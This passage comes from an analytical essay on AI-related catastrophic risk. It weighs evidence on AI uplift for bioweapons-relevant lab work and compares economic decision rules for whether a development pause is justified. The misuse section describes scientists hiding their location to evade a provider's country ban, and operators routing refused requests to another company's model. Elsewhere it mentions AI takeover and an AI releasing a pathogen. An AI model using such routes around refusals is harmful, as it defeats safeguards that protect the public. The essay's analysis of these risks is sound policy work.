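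That result counts against the claim that only a pause would be enough. A pause that prevented the entire AI-related increase would lower the annual risk by only 0.1 percentage points more than the safeguards would. However, the 0.4% is a forecast that assumes major economies adopt the safeguards, and nobody has observed them working at that scale.

### The trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory. They measured uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than with existing tools alone. Over eight weeks from June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial had 39 sessions of four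 hours each.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions and no human help. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Chance could easily produce a difference of one person. With so few successes, though, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants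 could have changed the result. It concludes that a large effect is unlikely and that measuring a smaller one precisely would require more participants.

Measures of partial progress favoured the AI group. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group, and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no benefit, and they had not planned the analysis in advance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

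The result surprised most forecasters. Before it came out, the median participant in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest but still expected AI to double the success rate, from 8% to 16%.

After seeing the results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision was reasonable, because the trial tested only one factor in the risk. It did not measure how many people want to cause a pandemic or how far a virus would spread, and it did not include anybody who was already skilled.

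AI helps beginners much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The researchers also had scores for experts using the internet on four of these sets, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help, so the novices were evidently not making full use of them.

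Earlier studies had found little benefit even on written tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a test by OpenAI in which GPT-4 gave 100 participants at most a mild advantage, too small to distinguish from chance. It also describes an exercise by the think tank RAND that found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI. These studies used different tasks, so their results do not establish a trend, but they are consistent with AI becoming a strong source of written advice well before it could make beginners competent in a laboratory.

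### How long the result will hold

The trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti, a senior author on the trial who also wrote the GovAI model, calls it a mid-2025 snapshot in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. He says the main obstacle is finding people who can run them, more than the cost, since this trial's $1.9 million is comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark.

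He also thinks trials may understate how much AI can help a determined user. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and 40% never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. He adds that the gap between test scores and laboratory results might have other explanations. He still thinks the trial suggests that the risk at the time was lower than most experts had inferred from the scores alone.

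How quickly the finding goes out of date depends on why the beginners failed. Biologists often stress tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire only by doing experiments. If the beginners failed mainly because they lacked this, improving the written advice would make little difference. But if the advice was wrong, newer models might remove much of the problem.

SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Incorrect advice was therefore a barrier in addition to the lack of tacit knowledge, and it is already shrinking. A beginner with correct instructions could still fail to carry them out, so only another laboratory trial can establish how much the greater accuracy helps.

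The forecasters expected slow change. After seeing the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of an AI-assisted group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Past errors suggest these predictions could be too high or too low. The forecasters had just overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, but participants in the institute's earlier study had underestimated AI's progress on the virology test by at least five years.

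Most of the forecasters would not put the risk very high even after a dramatic new result. Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak rose to 0.7% a year, or 1.3% if half the participants succeeded. The number of people who would attempt an attack and the chance that it would spread still limit the risk, however good AI becomes at teaching laboratory work.

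These figures are close to Righetti's 1.0%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped him run his survey of reviewers and both projects rely on expert judgement about the same rare event.

Specialised AI models could affect a different part of the risk. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had composed complete, working genomes for the first time. Sixteen of the designs became working bacteriophages, the kind of virus that prompted the warning in Sanders's letter. The models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, are trained on genomes, so the work does not show that a chatbot can guide a beginner through an experiment.

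The important question is whether anyone could do the same with viruses that infect people. In *Bird flu poses bigger pandemic threat than AI-generated virus*, Pickover quotes Wendy Barclay, a virologist at Imperial College London, as answering "yes, for sure". Barclay added that the potential for harm depends on how much scientists know about the virus, and that much is still unknown. Researchers also need that knowledge to develop drugs and vaccines. The bacteriophages make Righetti's more severe scenario, in which AI helps to discover new threats, somewhat more plausible, but they are not enough to estimate its probability.

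### Evidence of misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds evidence of actual use to the experiments and forecasts. It presents five cases in which people used the company's Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The company says that, to its knowledge, no other private company had published evidence of this kind about its own platform.

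The people involved were working scientists, some of them in state-supported programmes, who had hidden their location to get around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries. Anthropic says it does "not assert that they intended harm" and stresses that the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. It withheld the names of the people, institutions, countries and biological agents. This protects scientists who may have done nothing wrong and avoids spreading dangerous details, but it prevents outsiders from checking the company's judgement.

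None of the five cases involves the kind of lone attacker in Righetti's model. They are more relevant to accidents, which can also cause an epidemic, and to the possibility that AI helps people who already have skills and a laboratory. The trial with beginners did not measure how much AI helps such people. Righetti argues that researchers should start designing studies of experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

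The cases also provide some evidence on safeguards. Anthropic's filters confined one researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged their help limited and largely clerical. In another case, the operators of an unauthorised platform built a way to redirect requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. The experts who forecast a 0.4% risk with safeguards assumed that protections would apply across the leading models, which one company's filters cannot ensure on their own.

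Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models fell well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it has restricted their answers on a wide range of biological questions. This doesn't establish that the current models are dangerous, but it means the reassuring results from 2025 can't be assumed to apply to them.

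### The gap between a pandemic and extinction

A catastrophic pandemic is far more likely than one that kills everyone. The 2022 forecasting tournament covered engineered pathogens as well as AI, and Williams reports the median forecasts for three sizes of disaster in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| What an engineered pathogen does by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
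| Kills over 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Kills over 10% of people within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |

These figures cover all engineered pathogens, whether or not AI is involved, and they predate ChatGPT. The lower two rows come from the final survey, which only seven biorisk experts answered. The organisers had recruited some of the experts for their work on existential risk, so the group may not represent the field.

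The two groups are much closer on pandemics than on extinction. Their estimates differ by a factor of less than three for the death of 1% of humanity, about four for 10%, and a hundred for extinction. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether a terrible pandemic would kill nearly everybody. A pathogen that killed 99% of people would still leave 80 million alive, 16,000 times the tournament's threshold for extinction.

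The experts' high figure for extinction is hard to reconcile with their median forecasts of zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, both for states and for everyone else. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular causes. Or they may have been thinking of causes the questions left out, such as an AI that releases a pathogen itself. In that case, their 1% would partly reflect a fear of losing control of AI.

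Researchers at Imperial College London are closer to the superforecasters. Neil Ferguson, who directs its school of public health, told reporters that an extinction-level event from an AI-made virus was "highly unlikely", according to Pickover. He said that even with advanced AI, engineering pathogens still takes technologically sophisticated people, but that the barriers will fall over time. He also thought that the risks of AI advancing too quickly lay mostly outside biosecurity. Ferguson gave no number, so his remark is consistent with 0.01% or with a higher but still small figure.

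He and Barclay think the next pandemic is more likely to come from a virus that already exists, particularly H5N1 bird flu. The tournament's forecasts partly support them. Superforecasters thought a natural pathogen slightly more likely than an engineered one to kill a tenth of humanity (1% against 0.8%), but the biorisk experts thought it less likely (0.85% against 3%). Even if the Imperial researchers are right, a smaller risk from AI would add to the natural one and could still be worth reducing.

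In Righetti's model, AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, which comes to 12,000 expected deaths. The same increase in the chance of human extinction would mean 68 million expected deaths, given a population of eight billion. A politician who combines the probability from the pandemic forecasts with the death toll from the extinction warnings therefore overstates the expected loss by a factor of more than 5,000.

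## Rules for weighing a small chance of an enormous loss

Premise 2 of the argument is that the possible loss from AI is so large that the risk is intolerable. Whether that is right depends partly on how a government weighs the probability of a harm against its size. Economists, lawyers and safety regulators have developed several rules for this, which can lead to different conclusions from the same facts.

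Two cases show how the rules differ. In the extinction case, AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. In the epidemic case, AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people by 1.2 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected this increase once AI matched top virologists on a test.

### Expected loss and cost-benefit analysis

The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. With eight billion people alive, the extinction case comes to 800 million expected deaths (0.10 × 8 billion). The epidemic case comes to 1,200 a year (0.012 × 100,000).

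One of these figures is a total and the other is annual. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, uses the example of tsunami defences to explain why a government has to compare the annual cost of protection with the annual expected loss, not the total. If the 10% risk of extinction is spread evenly over a century, it is about 0.105% a year, or 8.4 million expected deaths annually. If it all falls within the next decade, expected deaths are 84 million a year. Expected annual deaths are therefore 7,000 to 70,000 times higher in the extinction case than in the epidemic case, depending on the period.

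In a cost-benefit analysis, a government adopts a policy if its benefits, measured in money, exceed its costs. To put a money value on lives saved, American agencies use the value of a statistical life. They estimate what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, mainly from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, gives $11.8 million as the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

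At $11.8 million a life, preventing the 1,200 deaths in the epidemic case would be worth about $14 billion a year. If the deaths fell evenly across the world, about 50 would be American, and a U.S. government that counted only its own citizens would value preventing them at $0.6 billion a year. Both figures leave out the economic damage, which can be larger than the value of the lives.

The method works less well for the extinction case. By the same arithmetic, removing a 10% risk of death would be worth $1.18 million to each American, which is more than most of them could pay. The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks, so it is a reasonable guide to the value of cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, but not of eliminating a 10% chance.

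### How catastrophes strain the method

Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended cost-benefit analysis of disasters in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Reason reported a talk in which he put the cost of a bioterrorist plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion: $7 million for each life, plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to avoid such an attack. On Posner's figures, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of the plague by at least 1 in 500,000. This calculation is useful when nobody knows the probability of the plague, because officials need only judge whether the spending is likely to reduce it by at least that much.

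The size of the loss can be as doubtful as its probability. A hostile review from the Mises Institute points out that Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, less than his figure for the plague. That is under $100,000 for each person then living, so he must have valued each life far lower than he did for the plague.

Extinction also prevents future lives, and people disagree about whether that is a loss in itself. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, explains that the value placed on those lives depends heavily on discounting, the practice of giving future benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 5%, one life today counts for more than eight billion lives 500 years from now. With no discounting, future people could count for more than everyone now alive. Leigh still argues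 against abandoning cost-benefit analysis, because the method forces governments to consider the size of the loss.

The economist Martin Weitzman set out his "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). People learn probabilities from experience, which includes very few extreme events. Their uncertainty about the extremes gives the distribution a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. Each extra unit of consumption also becomes more valuable as people get poorer, without limit as consumption approaches zero. In Weitzman's model, this value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the amount that society should sacrifice for a little protection is infinite, or depends entirely on an arbitrary cap.

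Weitzman called the result a "generalized precautionary principle". His main example was climate change, but he also listed pandemics and "runaway computer systems" as possible catastrophes. He asked whether the principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and admitted he didn't have the full answer.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In his simplified version, the probability of a very low level of consumption *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, so a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. An extra unit of consumption is worth *c*^(−α), where α measures aversion to risk, and its expected value is infinite only if α is at least *k* + 1. Nordhaus studied economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and took *k* to be about 3. The theorem would then require an α of at least 4, which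 he considered higher than most people's aversion to risk.

This evidence is of limited help with AI, since every country in his data survived. Nordhaus's other objection is more useful. Weitzman's theorem does not model policies, and Nordhaus points out that if no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect which policy we choose, however terrible they are. The same applies to any extinction risk that a pause would leave in place.

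The philosopher Corey Dethier argues that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities a government should consider at all.

### Pascal's mugging

To illustrate the problem, Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that a government could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the government should pay even when the chance of a collision is 10^(−1,000,000).

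Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. In the usual story, an unarmed stranger demands a passer-by's wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly false, but however small the chance that it is true, the stranger can name a number of victims so large that handing over the wallet has the better expected outcome. Anyone who always chooses the option with the best expected outcome would therefore give in to a large enough threat, whatever the stranger demanded.

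Counting future generations produces numbers of that size. Leigh cites an estimate that there could be a billion billion future people for each of the roughly 100 billion who have ever lived, or about 10^29 people. A one-in-10^20 chance of extinction would then mean a billion expected deaths. Nobody can estimate such a small probability. An opponent could reply that a halt has a slightly larger chance of causing extinction by some other route, and the decision would then depend on numbers that both sides had made up.

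Posner's treatment of particle accelerators is an example of this. According to The Harvard Crimson, his analysis implied 600 expected deaths from the possibility that an experiment would destroy the Earth. With about six billion people alive, that means a probability of one in ten million. Harvard physicists told the newspaper that there was no such risk. If they are right, the concrete-sounding figure of 600 should be zero.

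A 10% chance of extinction is not a Pascal's mugging, which relies on multiplying a negligible probability by an astronomical number. People take precautions against much smaller risks every day. The 10% estimate may be wrong, but even a 0.1% chance would mean an expected loss of eight million lives, counting only people now alive. The argument for a remedy could still become a Pascal's mugging if that remedy had only a minute chance of working.

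The danger is greater when the argument is about an engineered pandemic that kills nearly everyone, to which the median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance by 2100. If AI accounts for a tenth of this risk and a pause would remove a tenth of AI's share, the pause would lower the risk by one in a million, saving 8,000 of today's people in expectation. That benefit is about the same as seven years of the epidemic case. If we add 10^29 future people, it becomes 10^23 lives, and nothing lost by pausing could outweigh it. The biorisk experts' estimate of 1% would make the benefit a hundred times larger, and the argument would depend less on counting future people.

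One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Weitzman objected that such cut-offs are arbitrary, and that a small and imprecise probability is still not zero. Nordhaus preferred to treat the worst outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, since societies tolerate a tiny chance of ruin when preventing it would be extremely expensive. A legislator can also check whether the case for a policy survives without counting future generations, as the 10% argument easily does.

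### Weak and strong precautionary principles

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before the evidence is complete. Under its weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is not a good reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses a principle of this kind to argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It defends a duty to regulate, which need not mean halting development. The weak form does not help in choosing between a pause, safety tests and more research.

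The strong form of the precautionary principle places the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls this version "literally paralyzing", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. Applied to AI, it would forbid both further development, which might kill everyone, and a halt, which might delay cures for fatal diseases or leave the technology to a more reckless country. A supporter could avoid this contradiction by applying the principle only to new technologies and not to restrictions on them, but would then have to explain why deaths from a delayed medicine count for less than deaths from a new technology.

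Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposes a narrower version of the precautionary principle that covers only catastrophic worst cases. He gives three reasons. The first two are that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and that politicians tend to delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. Both are reasons to do cost-benefit analysis properly. The third is that sometimes nobody can assign a probability at all.

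### Maximin

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for situations in which people know what might happen but have no basis for saying how likely it is. It is named after Frank Knight, who distinguished such uncertainty from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests that AI may be an example, and asks on what basis anyone could choose between a 10% and a 60% chance of horrific harm within 50 years.

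Under the maximin rule, a government chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, which Sunstein quotes, option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Without any probabilities, B looks sensible. But if A were 99.99999% likely to pay the $100, many people would prefer it.

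Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can estimate the chance of extinction can therefore help the case for restrictions, which they oppose. If there are no usable probabilities, a supporter of a halt can drop the 10% and appeal to maximin, which doesn't need a probability.

The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule was reasonable under three conditions: the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the chooser cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes the chooser could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, which excludes the mugger's magic powers. AI arguably meets every condition except indifference to the gains. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

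In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. Under it, a society facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything on eliminating the first few and have nothing left for very bad harms that were 90% likely. In his 2024 essay, he allows maximin when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not cause extremely large losses. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable for AI and other threats when the chance of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he accepts that this may mean taking too many precautions.

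Maximin is also a weaker argument for a pause than it first appears, because it compares only worst cases and ignores how likely they are. If a pause lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, extinction is still the worst case with or without it, so the two options tie. Maximin would favor a halt only if the halt removed the possibility of extinction. Sunstein says that when two options have roughly equal downsides and one has a far better upside, a regulator should choose the one with the better upside. Here that would mean continuing to develop AI, which would be absurd if a pause halved the risk.

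Governments often know a little more than maximin assumes. When they know the range within which a probability lies, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty, he recommends break-even analysis. A regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, a pause is clearly justified if it would be worth its cost even at the smallest credible reduction in risk, and clearly unjustified if it would not be worth it even at the largest. Estimates of the chance of extinction run from well under 1% to more than 10%, so a pause may well fall between these two cases.

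### Tolerability limits

A tolerability limit is a maximum acceptable probability for a given harm. Under the strictest form, an activity whose probability of causing that harm exceeds the limit may not go ahead, whatever its benefits. This corresponds to the absolute reading of premise 2.

Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asks what risk limit should apply to physics experiments that might conceivably destroy the Earth. He calculates that, to be consistent with established policy on radiation hazards, the risk must be no higher than about 10^(−15) a year, even if we give no weight to future generations. With the six billion people alive at the time, that is about six millionths of an expected death a year.

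Scientists have sometimes accepted far higher risks. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, later suggested that Compton had made up the number. Physicists reviewing an accelerator at Brookhaven, New York, first described an upper bound of 1 in 5,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, and said that theory alone gave good reason to think the experiment was safe. Kent concludes that society should agree on limits before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, and that people with no stake in it should assess the risk.

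A 10% chance of extinction is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% is more than 1,000 times it, so the risk would exceed the limit whether they or the pessimists are right.

A limit on individual risk could allow the epidemic risk, while a limit on total expected deaths as strict as Kent's would forbid it. The epidemic risk raises each person's chance of dying in a given year by only about one in 6.7 million. By comparison, about 41,000 Americans, or roughly one in 8,000, die on the roads each year.

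Limits work best when stopping an activity also stops the risk, as when a regulator closes a reactor. If a pause would only lower the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, the risk would be far above any of these limits with or without the pause, and a government would need another rule to decide whether to pause.

### The two cases compared

The table applies each rule to both cases. For the tolerability limits, it spreads the 10% evenly over a century.

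| Rule | 10% chance of extinction | 1.2 points a year, 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 800 million deaths in total | 1,200 deaths a year |
| Cost-benefit analysis, at $11.8 million a life | Each tenth of a point removed is worth $3.9 trillion to Americans, before discounting | Removing the whole increase is worth $14 billion a year worldwide |
| Weak precautionary principle | Allows action without proof, does not select a remedy | Same |
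| Strong precautionary principle | Forbids continuing, and forbids a halt that carries risks of its own | Same |
| Maximin | Favours a halt only if it makes extinction impossible | No preference, since such an epidemic could happen without AI |
| Limit on individual risk, set at the US road death rate | About eight times too high | Over 800 times below the limit |
| Kent's limit, in expected deaths | About a trillion times too high | About 200 million times too high |

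The rules that take probability into account all justify very costly measures against a 10% chance of extinction, if those measures would reduce it. Their results for the epidemic differ much more. Cost-benefit analysis would justify spending $14 billion a year, slightly more than the $10.4 billion that Shulman and Thornley cite as the yearly cost of monitoring American wastewater for new pathogens. That could pay for a substantial programme of targeted measures, but it is probably far less than the cost of halting frontier AI. The epidemic risk alone therefore justifies a halt only if the rule sets a strict limit on total deaths, the epidemic would be much deadlier than assumed, or the halt would be very cheap.

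### The case for spending more

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They are responding to longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-run future and often argue that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent so many future lives. Shulman and Thornley think a democracy should not base its policy on this argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. They try to show that the interests of people already alive are enough to justify the extra spending.

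They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives a 17% chance of one within a century, or about 1.85% a decade. They propose a programme that includes vaccine research, protective equipment, wastewater monitoring, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety and governance. It would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and they expect it to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

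Given a world population of under nine billion, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The programme would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7% a year:

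$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion.

That is well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost if the reduction is 0.5 points, which the two consider more realistic, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%.

The weakest step is the assumption that the programme would lower the risk by 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure only as "a low bar", although on their cautious assumptions the programme would still break even at about 0.06 points. Their case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it can draw on experience. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect those measures to cost.

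This does not show that a halt would pass the same test. The programme lets AI development continue and allots at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley say some policies would impose extreme costs on people alive today, such as paying researchers large salaries to do other things in order to slow down dangerous technologies. They also warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of better goods and cures for diseases. But they do not estimate what a halt would cost or how much it would lower the risk. On their cautious assumptions, a halt that cut the risk by one percentage point over the decade would be worth about $6.5 trillion to the United States, so it would pass if it cost less than that.

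Cheaper measures can also reduce the benefit of a halt. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which safer research and pathogen monitoring would each halve a 1% risk. Whichever comes first removes half a percentage point, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point. A halt that followed effective safeguards would likewise have less risk left to remove. However, Shulman and Thornley also point out that a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for several countries that shared the cost. The same could be true of a halt by treaty.

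## How much risk the benefits of AI could justify

Premise 3 is that the benefits of continuing to develop AI do not outweigh the risk. Several economists have tried to compare the two by calculating a break-even risk, the probability of disaster at which a technology's expected benefits equal its expected losses. If the actual risk is higher, society is better off without the technology.

Most of these models have the same structure. An imaginary planner, who wants people to be as well off as possible, compares two futures. Without advanced AI, incomes grow at about their usual rate. With it, they grow much faster and people may live longer, but there is a chance δ that everyone dies at the start. Call total well-being *W*₀ without AI and *W*₁ with AI that goes well, and count death as zero. AI is then worth having if

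(1 − δ) × *W*₁ > *W*₀,

so the break-even risk is 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁. If AI would make the future twice as good, for example, the planner would accept a risk of up to 50%.

### Why wealth alone justifies little risk

An extra $1,000 a year matters far more to somebody living on $5,000 than to somebody living on $500,000. Economists use a number called relative risk aversion to measure how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being never rises above a fixed ceiling.

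Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets the scale with American figures. A year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. With risk aversion of 2, a person's well-being in a year is then 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's average:

- today's consumption: 7 − 1 = 6
- twice as much: 7 − 1/2 = 6.5
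- ten times as much: 7 − 1/10 = 6.9
- unlimited consumption: 7

People should therefore accept at most a 7.7% risk of immediate death (1 − 6/6.5) in exchange for permanently doubling their consumption. They should accept at most 14.3% even for unlimited wealth. With risk aversion of 1, they would accept about 10% for the doubling and any risk short of certain death for unlimited wealth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, finds the last result unappealing, and much of the economic literature assumes risk aversion above 1.

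The break-even risk is lower still if incomes would have grown without AI. In Jones's main model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, 1% of people die each year, and the planner discounts the future at 1% a year. With risk aversion of 2, the formula gives *W*₀ = 325 and *W*₁ = 341.7, so the break-even risk is 4.9%. The table gives Jones's other results, including those for a "singularity", in which AI immediately makes consumption unlimited.

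| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If AI only makes people richer, a 10% chance of extinction is too high in both of the lower rows, even if people become infinitely rich.

Small changes in the risk can also reverse the answer. In a simpler version of the model, each year of using AI brings 10% growth and a fixed chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 1 and a 1% annual chance of extinction, the planner uses AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the annual chance is 2%, the planner never uses AI.

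### Longer lives

AI could justify more risk if it also helped people live longer. Jones considers a case in which AI halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With risk aversion of 2, the break-even risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and Jones points out that they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

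Almost all of that 29% comes from medicine. If AI halved the death rate without speeding up growth, the same formula would give a break-even risk of about 26%. But if ordinary research and specialised AI models could halve the death rate without superintelligence, superintelligence would add only faster growth, and the break-even risk would fall to about 4%. A halt that leaves medical AI alone is therefore much easier to defend than one that stops it.

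Jones uses the halving of the death rate as an illustration, not a forecast. In the model it also happens immediately, whereas real treatments have to go through trials and reach patients around the world.

### A limit of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are far more cautious. They consider an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over society's main decisions. In their central scenario, this AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but does not lengthen lives. The scenario also assumes risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%. Under these assumptions, the planner accepts a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. The limit would be 45% with risk aversion of 1, and about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2.

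Growiec and Prettner get a much lower limit than Jones largely because they implicitly assume that people already consume far more than a subsistence level. They define subsistence as the level of consumption at which being alive is worth no more than being dead, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that much. The number looks like a yearly amount in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. People that far above subsistence would already have more than 99% of the well-being that wealth could ever give them, so AI could add almost nothing by making them richer.

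This assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If we use Jones's figure and change nothing else in the scenario, the break-even risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Anyone who cites 0.28% as the most risk society should accept is therefore relying on a value of life far above the one American regulators use.

Growiec and Prettner also ask what share of consumption the planner would give up each year, for ever, to make AI completely safe. They assume a 1% chance of extinction when AI takes over and a further 1% chance 50 years later. With risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up at least 10%, and 25% if growth is 30% and the discount rate is 3%. This result is less sensitive to the subsistence level, because at that risk aversion a year of life is worth only about 11 years of consumption.

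They present these as low estimates of risk, in line with those of the AI sceptic Yann LeCun, but they match his overall estimate of below 0.01% only by also assuming that a takeover is very unlikely. The 10% is what people would pay for complete safety if a takeover were certain, and no research programme can promise complete safety.

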